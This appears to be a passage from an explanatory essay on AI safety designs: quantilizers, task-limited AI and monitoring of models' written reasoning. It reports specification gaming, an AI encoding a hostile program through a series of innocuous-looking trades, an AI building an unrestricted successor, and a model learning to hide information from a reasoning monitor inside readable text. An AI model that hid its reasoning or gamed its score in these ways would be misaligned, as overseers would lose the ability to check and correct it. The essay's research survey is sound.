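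The plan may still be safe without the guarantee. If catastrophic plans are no more common among the best plans than among the others, the risk stays at one in a million however few plans the AI keeps. It rises to the limit only when all the catastrophic plans are near the top. Bensinger's argument is a reason to expect something like this, since he thinks most plans that achieve very ambitious goals are lethal. But his random plans come from a formal language, and plans that people would write might be different.

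The guarantee also weakens quickly when the AI makes many separate choices. If it keeps the best eighth of its options on each of two occasions, the harm can be 8 × 8 = 64 times the trusted level, instead of 8 times. Taylor gave the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A coin toss would have produced each trade half the time, but together the trades could encode the program for a hostile AI. A quantilizer can avoid this by choosing the whole series of trades at once, but then people have to trust a distribution over whole series.

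Ordinary plans may also have large effects that the score ignores. Suppose that through such effects, half the engineers' plans would save a thousand lives and the other half would cause a thousand deaths. These effects cancel out on average, so people have no reason to object to the engineers. But a quantilizer whose score happened to favour the harmful half would cause a thousand deaths nearly every time. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey concludes that plain imitation gives the only safe guarantee when hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad. He thought it was right to assume both kinds of effect for a fully general AI acting on its own, and left open whether a quantilizer could safely do any pivotal task.

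Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. One was a pinball game in which a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In another, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, so an AI that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising AI on the real aim in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, and only when they copied the best 1 per cent of the human examples. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may be one reason, because there were only 380 recorded pinball games, which left 38 to copy when quantilizers used the best tenth.

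Models have become far better at imitating people since those experiments, so it should now be easier to approximate a trusted distribution. *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A developer who used one would also have to stop at a fixed *q*, while a rival could keep searching for a better plan.

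### Tasks with an end

Developers could instead limit how much an AI does. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI, which Bostrom calls a genie, that follows a series of human orders, each requiring only a limited amount of effort and resources. If the mayor orders the AI to put 60 cubic metres of water in the tank by Friday, it can finish and stop. But if she orders it to make the town as healthy as possible, it can always do more, and more money, computers or influence would always help. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that such an AI could ask its users about an unclear order before and during the work, if it recognises that the order is unclear.

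A limited task may need only limited abilities. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky sums up this approach as "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure that a search returns the correct answer. For example, an AI that designs water filters doesn't need to look for ways to persuade the mayor, and if it never looks for them, nobody has to check whether it found any.

He also lists obstacles. Because of instrumental convergence, the AI would have reasons to acquire resources and improve its thinking in many different situations, and developers would have to prevent this in all of them. Forbidding one ability is also hard, because an AI can often derive it from more general ones. In item 8 of his list, in MIRI's edition, he compares this with building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. For example, the filter designer has to explain its design to the engineers, and an AI that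 can predict which explanation they will understand is close to being able to predict which one will persuade them.

Even an order with a clear end can lead to unlimited effort. Once the gauge reads 60, the AI may be 99.9 per cent sure that the tank holds enough, but it could become surer by installing more gauges and guarding them. If its developers tell it to stop at 99 per cent, it may still build a second AI that has no threshold, since that would also meet the target. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer might avoid this, because plans from its trusted source would seldom involve handing the job to such an AI.

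Of these limits, only task-directed AI is meant to allow a pivotal act. In principle, an AI could burn every GPU and then stop. But its plan for doing so could still depend on physics that nobody knows. The limit makes the AI less likely to do extra harm by pursuing open-ended goals, but it doesn't make the plan easier to follow. A developer who needed only one task done would lose little by accepting the limit, though a rival might move faster by letting an AI improve itself without restriction.

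### Reasoning in words

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers could use only plans that a model reached through reasoning written in text people can read. Unlike the limits discussed so far, this one began as a by-product of how developers already build their best systems, so at first they sacrificed almost nothing by adopting it.

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 for monitoring the text that models write as they reason. On hard problems, today's models use this text as working memory, so a model planning something harmful would often have to write down some of the plan, where a person or another AI could notice it. The researchers saw this safeguard as imperfect and fragile, because new designs or training methods could remove it, and they wanted developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

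The other checks often leave people to work out what each part of a plan is for. If they can also read the planner's reasoning, they may find the purpose written there, even for parts that look innocent on their own. But, as with step-by-step feedback, the written reasoning may not be what actually produced the plan.

The loan experiment shows how text can hide information while remaining readable. Every sentence about the two teachers made sense, and no one reading a single summary would have suspected a code. Farquhar and colleagues believed this was the first time anyone had seen a language model learn to hide information this way under standard reinforcement learning. They compare training a capable AI against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. They advise developers who use a monitor in training not to also reward the AI for later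 results, unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality and hid it in the tone instead. The model developed the code without the penalty because it already tended to avoid the subject and was rewarded for correct decisions. So developers can't be sure of keeping an AI's reasoning honest just by never punishing it for what it writes.

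However, the models had to hide very little. Each summary only had to convey a single yes or no, and the same model read it immediately afterwards. A secret plan to take over the world would need far more hidden text, or a model that could do much more of its thinking without writing anything down.

Models may be moving away from reasoning that people can check. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reading the model's reasoning had become a less reliable check in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. If this continues, developers may have to give up training methods that make a model faster or more capable in order to keep its reasoning readable. Customers can easily see that a rival's model is faster, but they can't see whether its written reasoning produced the answer. A developer that accepted this limit alone would therefore lose sales, unless outside evaluators could test for readable reasoning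 and its competitors had to pass the same test.
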